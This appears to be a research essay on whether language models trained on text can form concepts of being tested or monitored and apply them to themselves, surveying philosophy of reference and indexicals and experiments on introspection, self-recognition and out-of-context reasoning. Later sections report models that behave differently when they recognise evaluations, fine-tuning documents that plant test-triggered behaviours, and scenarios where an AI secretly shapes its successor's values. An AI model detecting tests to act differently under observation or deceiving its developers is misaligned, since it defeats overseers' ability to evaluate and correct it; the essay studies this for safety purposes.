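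The analogy seems right for transcripts of other conversations. But a prompt that a model is currently answering is more like a photograph from a camera attached to the computer. The network's answer would then at least depend on where the computer is. This weakens the analogy, but the network would still have to connect the picture with its own location.

They also recommend preferring simpler explanations, though a single state that tracks testing can be simpler than a long list of separate cues.

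### How a text-trained state might refer

Millière and Buckner stress in their survey that much depends on which theory of meaning one adopts. According to the theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a word can refer to a thing through a chain of use that leads back to it, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about the thing. On this view, someone who overhears the word "quark" and repeats it is talking about quarks. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the linguistic community.

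Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that being designed to reproduce past usage can replace this intention, and others that mechanical repetition is enough for a word to refer. But if mechanical repetition is enough, showing that a model's words refer does little to show that it has the concepts. The word "monitored" on a photocopied page also refers to monitoring, though the photocopier has no concept of it.

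Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger claim, which is about a model's internal states. They think a state refers to something if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about the thing through some causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state *because* it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. Unlike smoke, a frog's fly detector can be wrong, as when a bee sets it off, because evolution selected it for catching flies.

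Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text satisfies the first condition because its writers perceive and act in the world. This connection to the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. For the second condition, they rely mainly on post-training. If raters reward factually accurate answers, a model's success depends on how the world is, so training favours states that track the world. In a later blog post about the paper, they say that they argue only "more tentatively" that text prediction can sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formal domains such as board games. Their theory therefore supports the view that chatbots have grounded states more strongly than the view that text alone can ground them.

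Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that this theory of content became credible through its application to animals, whose detectors evolved for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing acceptable language, and only the human raters have any contact with the world. This difference is real, but it doesn't obviously break the second condition. A rater who checks an answer against the facts makes the reward depend on the facts, much as a teacher does when marking a pupil's work. A reader of the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, raises a more awkward problem. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states help them succeed, so the theory may attribute content to far too many systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this consequence, because they claim only that some states refer, which in their view does not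 imply a mind or any understanding.

A state might also refer to something we have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that what models represent is partly or fully "alien". Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, add that probes need labels that people choose, so they mostly find distinctions people already make. For example, a model could group exams with crosswords and courtroom questioning because all three involve short answers to pointed questions. A probe for exams might then pick up that broader state instead.

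### Structure recovered from text

There is evidence that models can recover the structure of things they know only from text. In a 2022 experiment described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour words with the three numbers computers use for each, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. GPT-3 then did well at producing the numbers for other colour words. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" in small grids made of text characters, and could still apply them when the whole grid was rotated. GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from the web, but memorisation is a less likely explanation for its success with the rotated grids.

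Structure alone cannot determine what a state is about, because many things can share the same structure. A map without names fits any two islands of the same shape. A few labelled points would show which island it depicts, and Patel and Pavlick's examples did the same for colours. This suggests that a model might not need a separate link to the world for every word, although even the labelled points in this experiment were text.

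The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner report that linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When researchers altered the activations to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the network has no single consistent model of the game and relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict.

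Recent results on language models are also mixed. Pierucci and colleagues cite work that found that models arrange weekdays and months in circles in their activations and use these circles in calendar arithmetic. They also discuss the hypothesis that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the comparisons for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, although the networks still placed the same items close together.

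These findings count against the claim that text carries no information about the structure of the world. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves determines the position on the board, whereas a conversation does not always determine whether anyone is testing the listener.

### TEST, RED and MONITORED

Some of the things that words refer to appear in a text model's input, though coconuts and colours do not. Training data contain billions of commas, often near the word "comma". Written tests are also text, and training data contain actual exam papers as well as descriptions of exams. When a developer tests a model with a written question, the question itself is in the input. In this respect TEST should be easier to ground than RED.

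The advantage is limited because the purpose that makes a question a test is usually not in the input. However, people have to infer the purpose too. Someone who takes an exam by post gets a sheet of paper, which is about as much as the model gets. A text model lacks evidence about red that sighted people have, but it has nearly the same evidence about a written test as they do.

Bender and Koller could answer that the exam candidate also has years of practice at working out what other people want, because children learn language through *joint attention*, in which child and caregiver attend to the same thing and both know it. That is a good answer, but it moves the dispute from reference to purposes, which people write about a great deal.

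MONITORED is harder. Suppose a company reviews a random 30 per cent of a model's conversations, and the model's input is the same either way. Then

P(monitored | input) = P(monitored) = 0.3

for every input, and no training could teach the model to tell which conversations the company will review. People are in the same position with a well-hidden camera, and they still have the concept, so having it can't require detecting every case. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, though, a state has to carry some information about monitoring, and a form of monitoring that never affected any text could not provide it.

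Monitoring often does leave traces. A prompt may mention that staff read the logs, or a user may quote something from earlier in the conversation, which shows that somebody has read it. From these traces, a learner could form the concept of someone secretly reading its words by combining simpler concepts, as Harnad allowed. But nobody replies to a model during pretraining. Pretraining text can include real test questions, written for other people, while it mostly presents monitoring through descriptions and through the effects of monitoring on what people write.

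### What would count against the sceptic

Bender and Koller's argument makes a testable prediction. They thought that an octopus without access to meaning could handle new topics only by memorising endless pairs of messages and replies. Researchers could take a pretrained-only model whose training text never mentioned a certain kind of test, such as a bank sending its own staff fake scam emails. They would describe the practice without calling it a test and ask what would happen if the staff knew in advance. It would count against the prediction if the model regularly answered that a warning would defeat the purpose of the exercise but would be useful if the emails came from real criminals, because the model could not have memorised that answer.

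A sceptic could still reinterpret the result. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that accurate translation by systems trained only on separate texts in each language would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If sceptics can reclassify every success this way, the claim is no longer a prediction. The complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp* don't have this problem, because researchers can answer them by reporting how often a behaviour occurs and using proper controls.

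Someone might also claim that a model's internal states merely correlate with tests and never *represent* anything as a test. Millière and Buckner use a grammar example to describe a way to investigate such claims. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe classifies its internal state as "plural", change the state to "singular", and see whether the verb changes too. They could do the same when a model mistakes an ordinary request for a test. If changing only the corresponding state ended the mistake, this would be evidence that the model had misrepresented the request. The evidence would still depend on a theory of the state's function, so it would not persuade someone who rejects all such theories.

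No behavioural result could refute a sceptic who accepts that the octopus never makes a mistake. Cojocariu concludes that no evaluation carried out in language can distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the blog post, says that no causal description could capture understanding. These claims may be true, but they are compatible with any behaviour, so they don't help a developer predict whether a model will notice that it is being tested or act differently when it does.

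## From "models are tested" to "I am being tested"

Even if text can teach a model what tests are, the model may never recognize that it is being tested. Similarly, an amnesiac Brad Pitt could read about himself in a newspaper without realizing that the article is about him. John Perry and David Lewis made the debate over such cases famous in 1979.

### The shopper and the two gods

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter. Eventually he realised that the sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he only changed what he was doing once he believed "I am making a mess".

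"I" is an *indexical*, a word whose reference depends on who says it, when or where. Perry argues that no description can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. Even if he thought that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. "Now" works similarly. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon stays in his office until he realises that it is noon now. Perry also imagines two lost campers who accept all the same sentences in a guidebook but disagree about where they are.

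Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so they must lack some knowledge other than facts about their world. Lewis concludes that having this knowledge means ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He calls such beliefs *de se*, "about oneself".

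Lewis also explains how reading can help, using another of Perry's examples. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library. He can't work out where he is from the books alone, but he can also see the shelves around him. If he learns that exactly one person is looking at shelves like these, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he can conclude that he is Lingens and that he is on the sixth floor. The books help only because he already has a belief about himself, namely that he is seeing these shelves.

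Some philosophers think these cases are nothing special. A reader can know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, and perhaps Perry's ignorance in the supermarket was of the same kind. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can cure the first kind of ignorance but not the second. The reader only has to learn that Twain is Clemens, while the two gods have no more objective facts to learn. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) objects instead that people can generally act without taking account of the relation that a word like "I" expresses. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintained that some indexicals are essential in the sense he had meant.

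### A model that has read everything about tests

Suppose a model called M has learned every published fact about how developers evaluate models, including the questions in every public benchmark, who runs each benchmark, and that M's developer tests M before release. Two copies of M receive the same benchmark question, one in an evaluation and the other from a student who pasted it into a chat for help. Like Perry's campers, the copies would mark the same sentences as true, even though only one of them is being tested.

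Each copy also has a prompt, which corresponds to the shelves Lingens can see. M can reason that the question comes from a benchmark, that developers use benchmarks to test models, and that the system reading the question is therefore probably being tested. It still has to recognize that system as itself. Neither copy could be certain, because their prompts are identical. But "I am probably being tested" is a belief about oneself, as "I am being tested" is, so a model can apply the concept to itself and be unsure or wrong. M also has the professor's problem, since it can know that its developer tests M before release without knowing whether the release has happened.

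If *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* is right, M might behave differently in tests without any such belief. People duck from a flying object without first thinking about who they are. Training could similarly connect the look of a benchmark question directly with careful answers. A difference in behaviour between tests and ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that M thinks "I am being tested". But a direct connection of this sort wouldn't help M use a fact that it has only read about "M", just as the amnesiac actor can't use the fact that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine.

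### What could supply the missing step

The simplest way a model might get from "models are tested" to "I am being tested" is through a prompt that says "you are an AI and this is a test". But most uses of "you" in the training text address a character or a human reader, so the prompt helps only if the model takes "you" to mean the system producing the reply.

Fine-tuning on an assistant's answers could teach a model to go from "models are tested" to "I am being tested." In those answers, "I" refers to an AI talking to a user, and training adjusts the model to write from that position. Developers can also include statements about who the model is, as with Olmo's identity prompts.

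A third candidate is the model's exposure to its own outputs. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model never sees the consequences of its outputs during pretraining, so it has no incentive to recognise those outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model reads back each word it has written, and its score depends on those words. This could teach it to treat some text as its own.

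Finally, a model might have access to its own internal states. When it processes a token, it can draw on activations it computed for earlier tokens. The architecture therefore makes some access possible, but whether the model's statements about itself use that access depends on training.

| Candidate | Human documents only | Any text to predict | All but reward on own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt saying "you are an AI" | yes, if earlier training was | yes, if earlier training was | yes, if earlier training was |
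| Fine-tuning on an assistant's answers | only if people wrote them | yes | yes |
| Own outputs in reinforcement learning | no | no | no |
| Access to internal states | depends on the stage that produces it | depends on the stage | depends on the stage |

A prompt is text, but it doesn't train the model, so whether using one fits a given reading of the question depends on how the model learned to understand it. Even so, a model that needs the prompt has been told its situation rather than discovering it.

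### Models that describe how they were trained to behave

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way and then asked the models about themselves. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model they had trained to make risky choices described itself as risk-seeking. Nobody had trained it to describe itself this way.

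Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used the same settings to find out how small a change to a model is enough to produce self-awareness. In one, they trained a model to prefer risky options, such as a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, by changing a single layer with the simplest possible adapter (a small addition to the weights). All of the model's answers to questions about its attitude to risk then counted as self-aware. The figure was 85 per cent for a model trained to write insecure code. For models trained to manipulate someone into saying a secret word, it was 66 per cent when the word was "ring" and 56 per cent when it was "spring". Adding one fixed steering direction to the activations, with no adapter, worked about as well.

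The steering result suggests that a model could report its preference for risk without knowing anything about itself. A constant push towards risk would make it choose the gamble and also say "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. One could check this by asking the model what other people prefer. If it now says that everybody likes risk, it has learned something about risk rather than about itself in particular. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the directions for risk and for insecure code were unrelated. Steering with one hardly affected self-descriptions in the other domain, so there is no sign of a general ability to look up one's own habits.

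Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, did ask a model about others as well as itself. He trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes. When asked what it would cook with, the model avoided all five for 4 per cent of dishes before training and about 90 per cent after. But it also became less likely to say that a professional chef would use any of the five, from 93 per cent of traditional dishes before training to 36 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 14 per cent after reinforcement learning. The model had mostly learned to avoid these words, whether the question was about itself or a chef.

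Agarwal then tried to teach the difference directly. He rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients when the question was about itself and for including them when it was about a chef. The two rewards conflicted throughout training, and the model ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere. This was a small study with a small adapter, so a larger model might well succeed. But it shows that rewarding a model for treating itself differently from others doesn't automatically teach it the distinction.

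The trained models were also worse at listing what they avoid. They named on average 0.16 of the five ingredients after supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.48 before. But the original model had no such rule to report, and a model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble saying that it avoids garlic. Agarwal thinks that the models can still access their constraints, because a model's answers about what it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy. However, garlic was missing from only 19 per cent of the recipes in that comparison, which doesn't fit a model that has learned to leave it out. The accuracy figure may therefore be weak evidence about the trained models.

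Other work also suggests that self-description is patchy. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) got models to describe all seven behaviours trained into them, but only with an additional adapter. An earlier method of the same type missed some behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Lindsey reports an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are. Since a model is most similar to itself, it can predict itself best without introspection.

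### Recognising one's own writing

A model that can tell which text it wrote might have something like Lingens's view of the shelves. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave a chat model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The model distinguished its own texts from human ones in three of four collections, with accuracies of 57, 61 and 66 per cent. The pretrained-only version scored between 48 and 51 per cent on all four, no better than guessing.

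The chat model may only have recognised the style of AI assistants. When the researchers showed it two texts side by side, trimmed to the same length, it could still tell its own from a person's but mostly not from another chatbot's. They also found a direction in its activations that made it claim or deny having written almost any text. This direction had little effect on answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question, so its effect wasn't just to make the model more agreeable.

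Asvin G. and Lindsey measured recognition without asking the model anything, using its *entropy*, which is low when the model is confident about the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. In their units, entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 if two are equally likely. Five chat models each answered the same 20 prompts, and each model was then given all five sets of responses. Every model had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. The pretrained-only version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference. Among the chat models tested, the difference was absent in the smallest and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in the largest.

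Olmo 3 again shows how the effect develops during training. The effect was essentially absent after pretraining alone. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more confident on its own text, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's reply. After DPO, the effect also appeared when the text was in the user's turn or had no chat formatting, and reinforcement learning strengthened it somewhat. So a limited form of recognition can come from predicting text in the middle sense, without training on the model's own outputs.

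"Recognition" may be too strong a word, though. A model's own text consists of words it gave a high probability, and Asvin G. and Lindsey show that unsurprising input makes a model more confident about what comes next. This effect appears to some extent even in the pretrained-only model, and post-training may amplify it without giving the model any concept of an author. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models can report when someone else has written part of their reply, but that they do so through a different mechanism.

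### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey tested whether models can report on states that appear nowhere in the prompt. To get a direction for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this direction to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word.

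Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best of the models tested, all of which are older than Sonnet 4.5. Pretrained-only models often claimed to detect injections when there were none, and none of them succeeded at a higher rate than they made this mistake.

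Macar, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in open-weight models (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). The pretrained-only version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials that had one and 42 per cent of trials that didn't. The chat version reported 10.8 per cent of injections at a moderate strength and made no false reports. When the researchers removed the direction that makes the chat version refuse requests, its detection rate rose to 63.8 per cent and its false report rate to 7.3 per cent. Post-training thus seems to teach models both to notice injections and to deny that they have thoughts at all.

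After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo made more false reports than correct ones, but after DPO, correct reports exceeded false ones by about 10 percentage points. Macar and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model on 5,000 pairs of answers. Standard DPO gave an advantage of 14 points, while supervised training on the chosen answers alone left the model 14 points worse than guessing. DPO also worked to some extent on a model that had skipped supervised fine-tuning. The ability therefore doesn't need reward on the model's own outputs, but it does seem to need contrasts between answers, which the middle reading of "text alone" excludes and the loosest allows.

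Written information can still make a large difference. According to *Latent Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected concepts, although its internal activity clearly registered them. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Rather as with Lingens in the library, the description helps a system that already has something to apply it to.

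### Could the reports be imitation?

People write a lot about what goes on in their minds, and a model trained on this writing can produce convincing reports without examining its own states. Lindsey accepts that this often happens. When he injected a concept into Opus 4.1, the model sometimes added that the thought felt intense or out of place, and he considers such details likely embellishments. He counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and doesn't rely on the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state *as* its own, which his experiments don't show directly.

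Pure imitation can't explain why the model names the right concept, since the prompt is the same whichever concept the experimenter injects. A more serious possibility is that the injection makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and that saying "yes, I detect a thought" is an easy way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. He also asked unrelated questions to which the answer is normally no, and injections at the same strength didn't make the model say yes more often. Macar and colleagues got similar results even when the prompt penalised mentioning any concept.

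Another experiment used *prefilling*, in which someone else writes part of the model's reply. Lindsey made the model answer "bread" where the word didn't fit and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. When he injected the bread direction into the activations *before* the word, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the word, didn't have this effect. The model's answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state and not just on whether the word fit the conversation.

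These controls make it hard to dismiss all such reports as imitation, but the model may be detecting something quite simple. Macar and colleagues traced detection to internal features that support the default answer "no". Unusual activity switches these features off. Such a mechanism can detect an anomaly without representing it as happening to *me*. Better introspection wouldn't reveal a test either, because an examiner doesn't inject anything. The evidence for a test is in the prompt, or in what the model knows about similar prompts.

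### Does a predictor need the extra step?

Someone could object that the step from "models are tested" to "I am being tested" is an illusion. Training text is full of people saying "I", and to predict what they say next, a model has to work out who is speaking and in what circumstances. If the prompt looks like an evaluator questioning an AI system, the model will probably predict what such a system would write, which might be "I think this is a test". That prediction becomes the model's reply, and it is true of the model, which needed only its knowledge of who says what to produce it.

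This fits the view that a pretrained model is a *simulator*. Asvin G. and Lindsey attribute the idea to a writer known as Janus and to Murray Shanahan. On this view, the model can play any character in its training text and has no identity of its own. Post-training makes it play the Assistant most of the time, but it doesn't necessarily identify with the Assistant.

Defenders of the extra step can reply that in this case "I" refers to a character, whose circumstances only happen to match the model's. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to continue a scene in which a robot takes an exam. The robot should say "I'm being tested", although the chatbot is not. If a safety tester instead asks for a scene in which a robot helps with the shopping, the robot shouldn't mention tests, even though the chatbot is being tested. A model that applies the concept to itself should be able to write both scenes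 correctly and then say, outside the story, whether the conversation looks like a test.

A good predictor might manage this too, by working out the circumstances of the conversation as well as those of the story. If so, the dispute is partly about words. On Lewis's account, to have a belief about oneself is to ascribe a property to oneself, and one could argue that a model does this whenever its picture of the outermost conversation guides its behavior, without needing a special inner word for "I". This seems to be the best version of the objection, but it requires the model to treat the outermost conversation differently from those it has only read, and pretraining gives it no obvious reason to.

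The injection experiments provide some evidence on this point. The pretrained-only Gemma model answered roughly as if it were guessing what an AI in such a transcript would say, regardless of its activations. The chat version's reports did depend on its activations. When Macar and colleagues swapped the user and assistant roles, or removed them, it detected fewer injections but still made no false reports. It started to report injections that hadn't happened only when they rewrote the exchange as a story, or as a conversation between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob. So after post-training, the model's reports can track its own state even when it isn't speaking as the assistant, though less reliably.

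But that result concerns internal states, which a model can't learn about from the prompt. A pretrained-only model can often judge from the prompt whether a conversation looks like a test, so it might apply BEING TESTED to the outermost conversation even though it fails to notice injected concepts. The scenes with the robot would be a fairer experiment for such a model, as long as the evaluator's questions outside the story didn't reveal the answer.

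## What models do after reading documents about their situation

Researchers can test what a model learns from text by changing only its training text and then putting the model in the situation the text describes. Berglund and colleagues did this in 2023. They worried that a model might learn about a safety test from papers and code in its training data and later use that knowledge to pass the test. They called the ability to use facts from training that do not appear in the prompt *out-of-context reasoning*.

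### Chatbots that exist only in documents

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of whatever country the user mentions. They took models that had only been pretrained, including the largest GPT-3, and fine-tuned them on descriptions of these chatbots without any examples of their replies. They then gave each model a prompt with a chatbot's name and a question. To respond correctly as Pangolin, the model had to reply in German to an English question about the weather, although the prompt never mentioned German.

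At first this didn't work. After training on 300 copies of each one-sentence description, GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer at most 6 per cent of the time. It had scored 2 per cent before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17 per cent. Adding sample replies from three other chatbots helped only when some of the descriptions were paraphrases.

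It isn't clear why paraphrases matter so much, but another finding may help explain it. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not become more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor was, apparently because it had learned the fact in only one direction. Paraphrases present the same fact in several orders, as the web usually does, so the paraphrased training set was also more realistic.

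Larger models did better in both families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions in reply to new prompts, but they were much worse at acting on them. This was partly because small models are bad at the tasks even when the instructions are in the prompt.

All the models did poorly when they had to combine information from two documents. For example, one document said that the company Latent had released the chatbot Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9 per cent across the seven chatbots. Real tests would often require such inferences, because a benchmark question doesn't include the title of the paper that describes it.

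Descriptions also affected what a model learned from rewards. Berglund and colleagues trained a small LLaMA model to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive tone and a further 10 for writing in German. A model already trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote 88 per cent of its reviews in German and received an average reward of about 9.2, while one without that training did not learn to write in German and levelled off at 0.94. But the first model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot, so by then the rewards affected its behaviour more than the descriptions did.

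These experiments show that a model can act on descriptive knowledge. Because the prompt told the model which chatbot to be, it could treat Pangolin as a character to play, so the experiments don't show that it applied the knowledge to itself.

### Building a concept and redirecting one

GPT-3 could already write German before it was trained on documents about Pangolin, and Berglund and colleagues list this as a limitation. The documents connected an ability it already had to a new name. Text can *redirect* a concept by attaching it to a new name, as it did here, by extending it to new cases, or by changing what the model does when the concept applies. Text *builds* a concept if it enables the model to represent something it could not represent before.

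Redirecting a concept the model already has takes far less information than teaching it a new one. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure, a model that already knows 1,000 habits a chatbot might have needs only log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, to learn that Pangolin's habit is answering in German. A model that had never seen German would also have to learn the language.

The difference between redirecting an existing concept and building a new one matters for the dispute about innate concepts. A radical nativist can accept any amount of redirecting, since it resembles what the volunteer in Fodor's example does when he learns that "flurg" applies to green things. Only building would count against the claim that nobody learns new concepts. Redirecting may matter just as much to a developer, because a model with a borrowed or pre-existing concept of a test can still behave differently when it is tested.

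In some later experiments, models did more than attach a new name to an existing behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on data points that each gave only part of the information about a hidden fact. The models worked out the fact and used it in quite different tasks. A model might similarly discover something about its situation that no document states, for instance that one developer's tests keep reusing the same twelve names for the simulated users. Such a model can't be repeating a sentence from its training text, but it may have used the clues to choose among things it could already represent, which would still be redirecting.

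Another result concerns the date. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it then behaved more broadly as if it came from that century. The training changed how the model used what it already knew about the period. It is hard to say whether the model believed it was living then or only adopted the period's style.

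### Working out which chatbot one is

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closer to testing whether a model applies what it has read to itself. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots, again without samples of the chatbots' replies. They then showed the model a conversation in which it appeared to have answered several questions in one chatbot's manner, and asked it for its name and how it behaves.

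After German replies, GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin, and named Pangolin more often than the other two chatbots. Models not trained on the descriptions could not do this. But GPT-4o had trouble recognising itself as Albatross, which always answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, or as Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. After a series of replies full of such words, it became *less* likely to call itself Axolotl. The trained models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

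The descriptions are like the biography of himself that Lingens reads in the library, and the earlier replies are like the shelves he can see. For Pangolin, at least, GPT-4o connected the descriptions to the replies. But the experimenters had arranged most of that connection by placing the replies in the assistant's turn and asking "what is your name?" of a model that post-training had already taught to answer such questions about itself. The experiment is therefore evidence of a modest kind of first-person application, in which the descriptions supplied only the name that the model applied to itself.

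### Documents about evaluations

Other researchers have written documents about training and testing. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a model behaved differently after it learned about its training situation from documents.

In a more recent study reported by Heidari and colleagues, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then gave safer answers on safety benchmarks, without ever mentioning that they might be in a test. Perhaps they recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. But documents about safety tests presumably also explain which answers count as safe, and a model could learn to give such answers everywhere. Comparing the models' answers to test questions with their answers to similar requests from real users would help to separate these explanations. If the models were safer only in tests,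 that would suggest they recognised the tests, though not necessarily that they applied what they had read to themselves.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models print a section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After training, the model printed the sign when answering prompts it considered evaluations, and reasoned at length about whether prompts were evaluations. A section sign normally has nothing to do with being tested, so the model can't have learned this behavior from novels or forum threads.

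The documents described X100 models without identifying the reader as one. The model followed the rule more reliably when the prompt identified it as an X100, as one would expect if it had learned from the documents how X100 models behave and from the prompt that it was one. The published rates are for the finished model, which was later trained on edited versions of its answers, so they cannot be attributed to the documents alone. On MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions, this model printed the sign in 91 per cent of answers when the prompt did not identify it, and in nearly all answers when the prompt identified it as an X100. When the prompt added that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1 per cent.

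On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model that had learned it was an X100 printed the sign only 5 per cent of the time. The rate was 94 per cent when the prompt also said it was being evaluated. So the model had learned what to do in an evaluation but had not become good at detecting this kind of evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues' documents seem to have attached a new response to a concept the model already had. The original Qwen model mentioned that it was facing a test question in 45 per cent of its reasoning on one benchmark, before it read about Guild AI.

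Models can apparently adopt claims from unconvincing text. A human reader might distrust 164,000 documents that all seem to come from the same program, but in *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B adopted the claims in documents of this type when trained on them, even though it rated them as highly synthetic when asked. Either training involved no judgment of how realistic the documents were, or that judgment made little difference. This fits the earlier suggestion that a network doesn't test a hypothesis before adopting it.

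Models can learn to favour one source over another, however. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news outlets. When one outlet's descriptions were right for 75 per cent of the chatbots whose behaviour GPT-3 could check, GPT-3 followed that outlet's descriptions of the other chatbots 92 per cent of the time. So a model might discount false claims about AI testing if its other training text contradicted them, but it probably won't discount them just because they look fake.

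### Changing what a model reads about AI from the start

The experiments above all began with a model that already had some idea of what an AI is. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from random weights and varied what the training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text followed by a 50-billion-token midtraining stage.

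One version of the model was trained on ordinary text. For another, an automatic filter removed documents that discuss AI or portray intelligent machines as evil. These made up 9.3 per cent of the documents in pretraining and 7.9 per cent in midtraining. Two more versions were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. In one set of synthetic documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions act against the wishes of the people in charge, which researchers call *misaligned* behaviour. In the other, they act as those people would want, which is called *aligned* behaviour.

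Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In a typical question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it share the AI's own values. The synthetic documents dealt with situations from 2,671 of these questions, with roughly 2,800 documents per question in each set. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

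The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "At the end" means a short extra stage after midtraining. The last column uses the questions that had matching documents.

| AI text in training | Pretrained-only, matching documents | Pretrained-only, no matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
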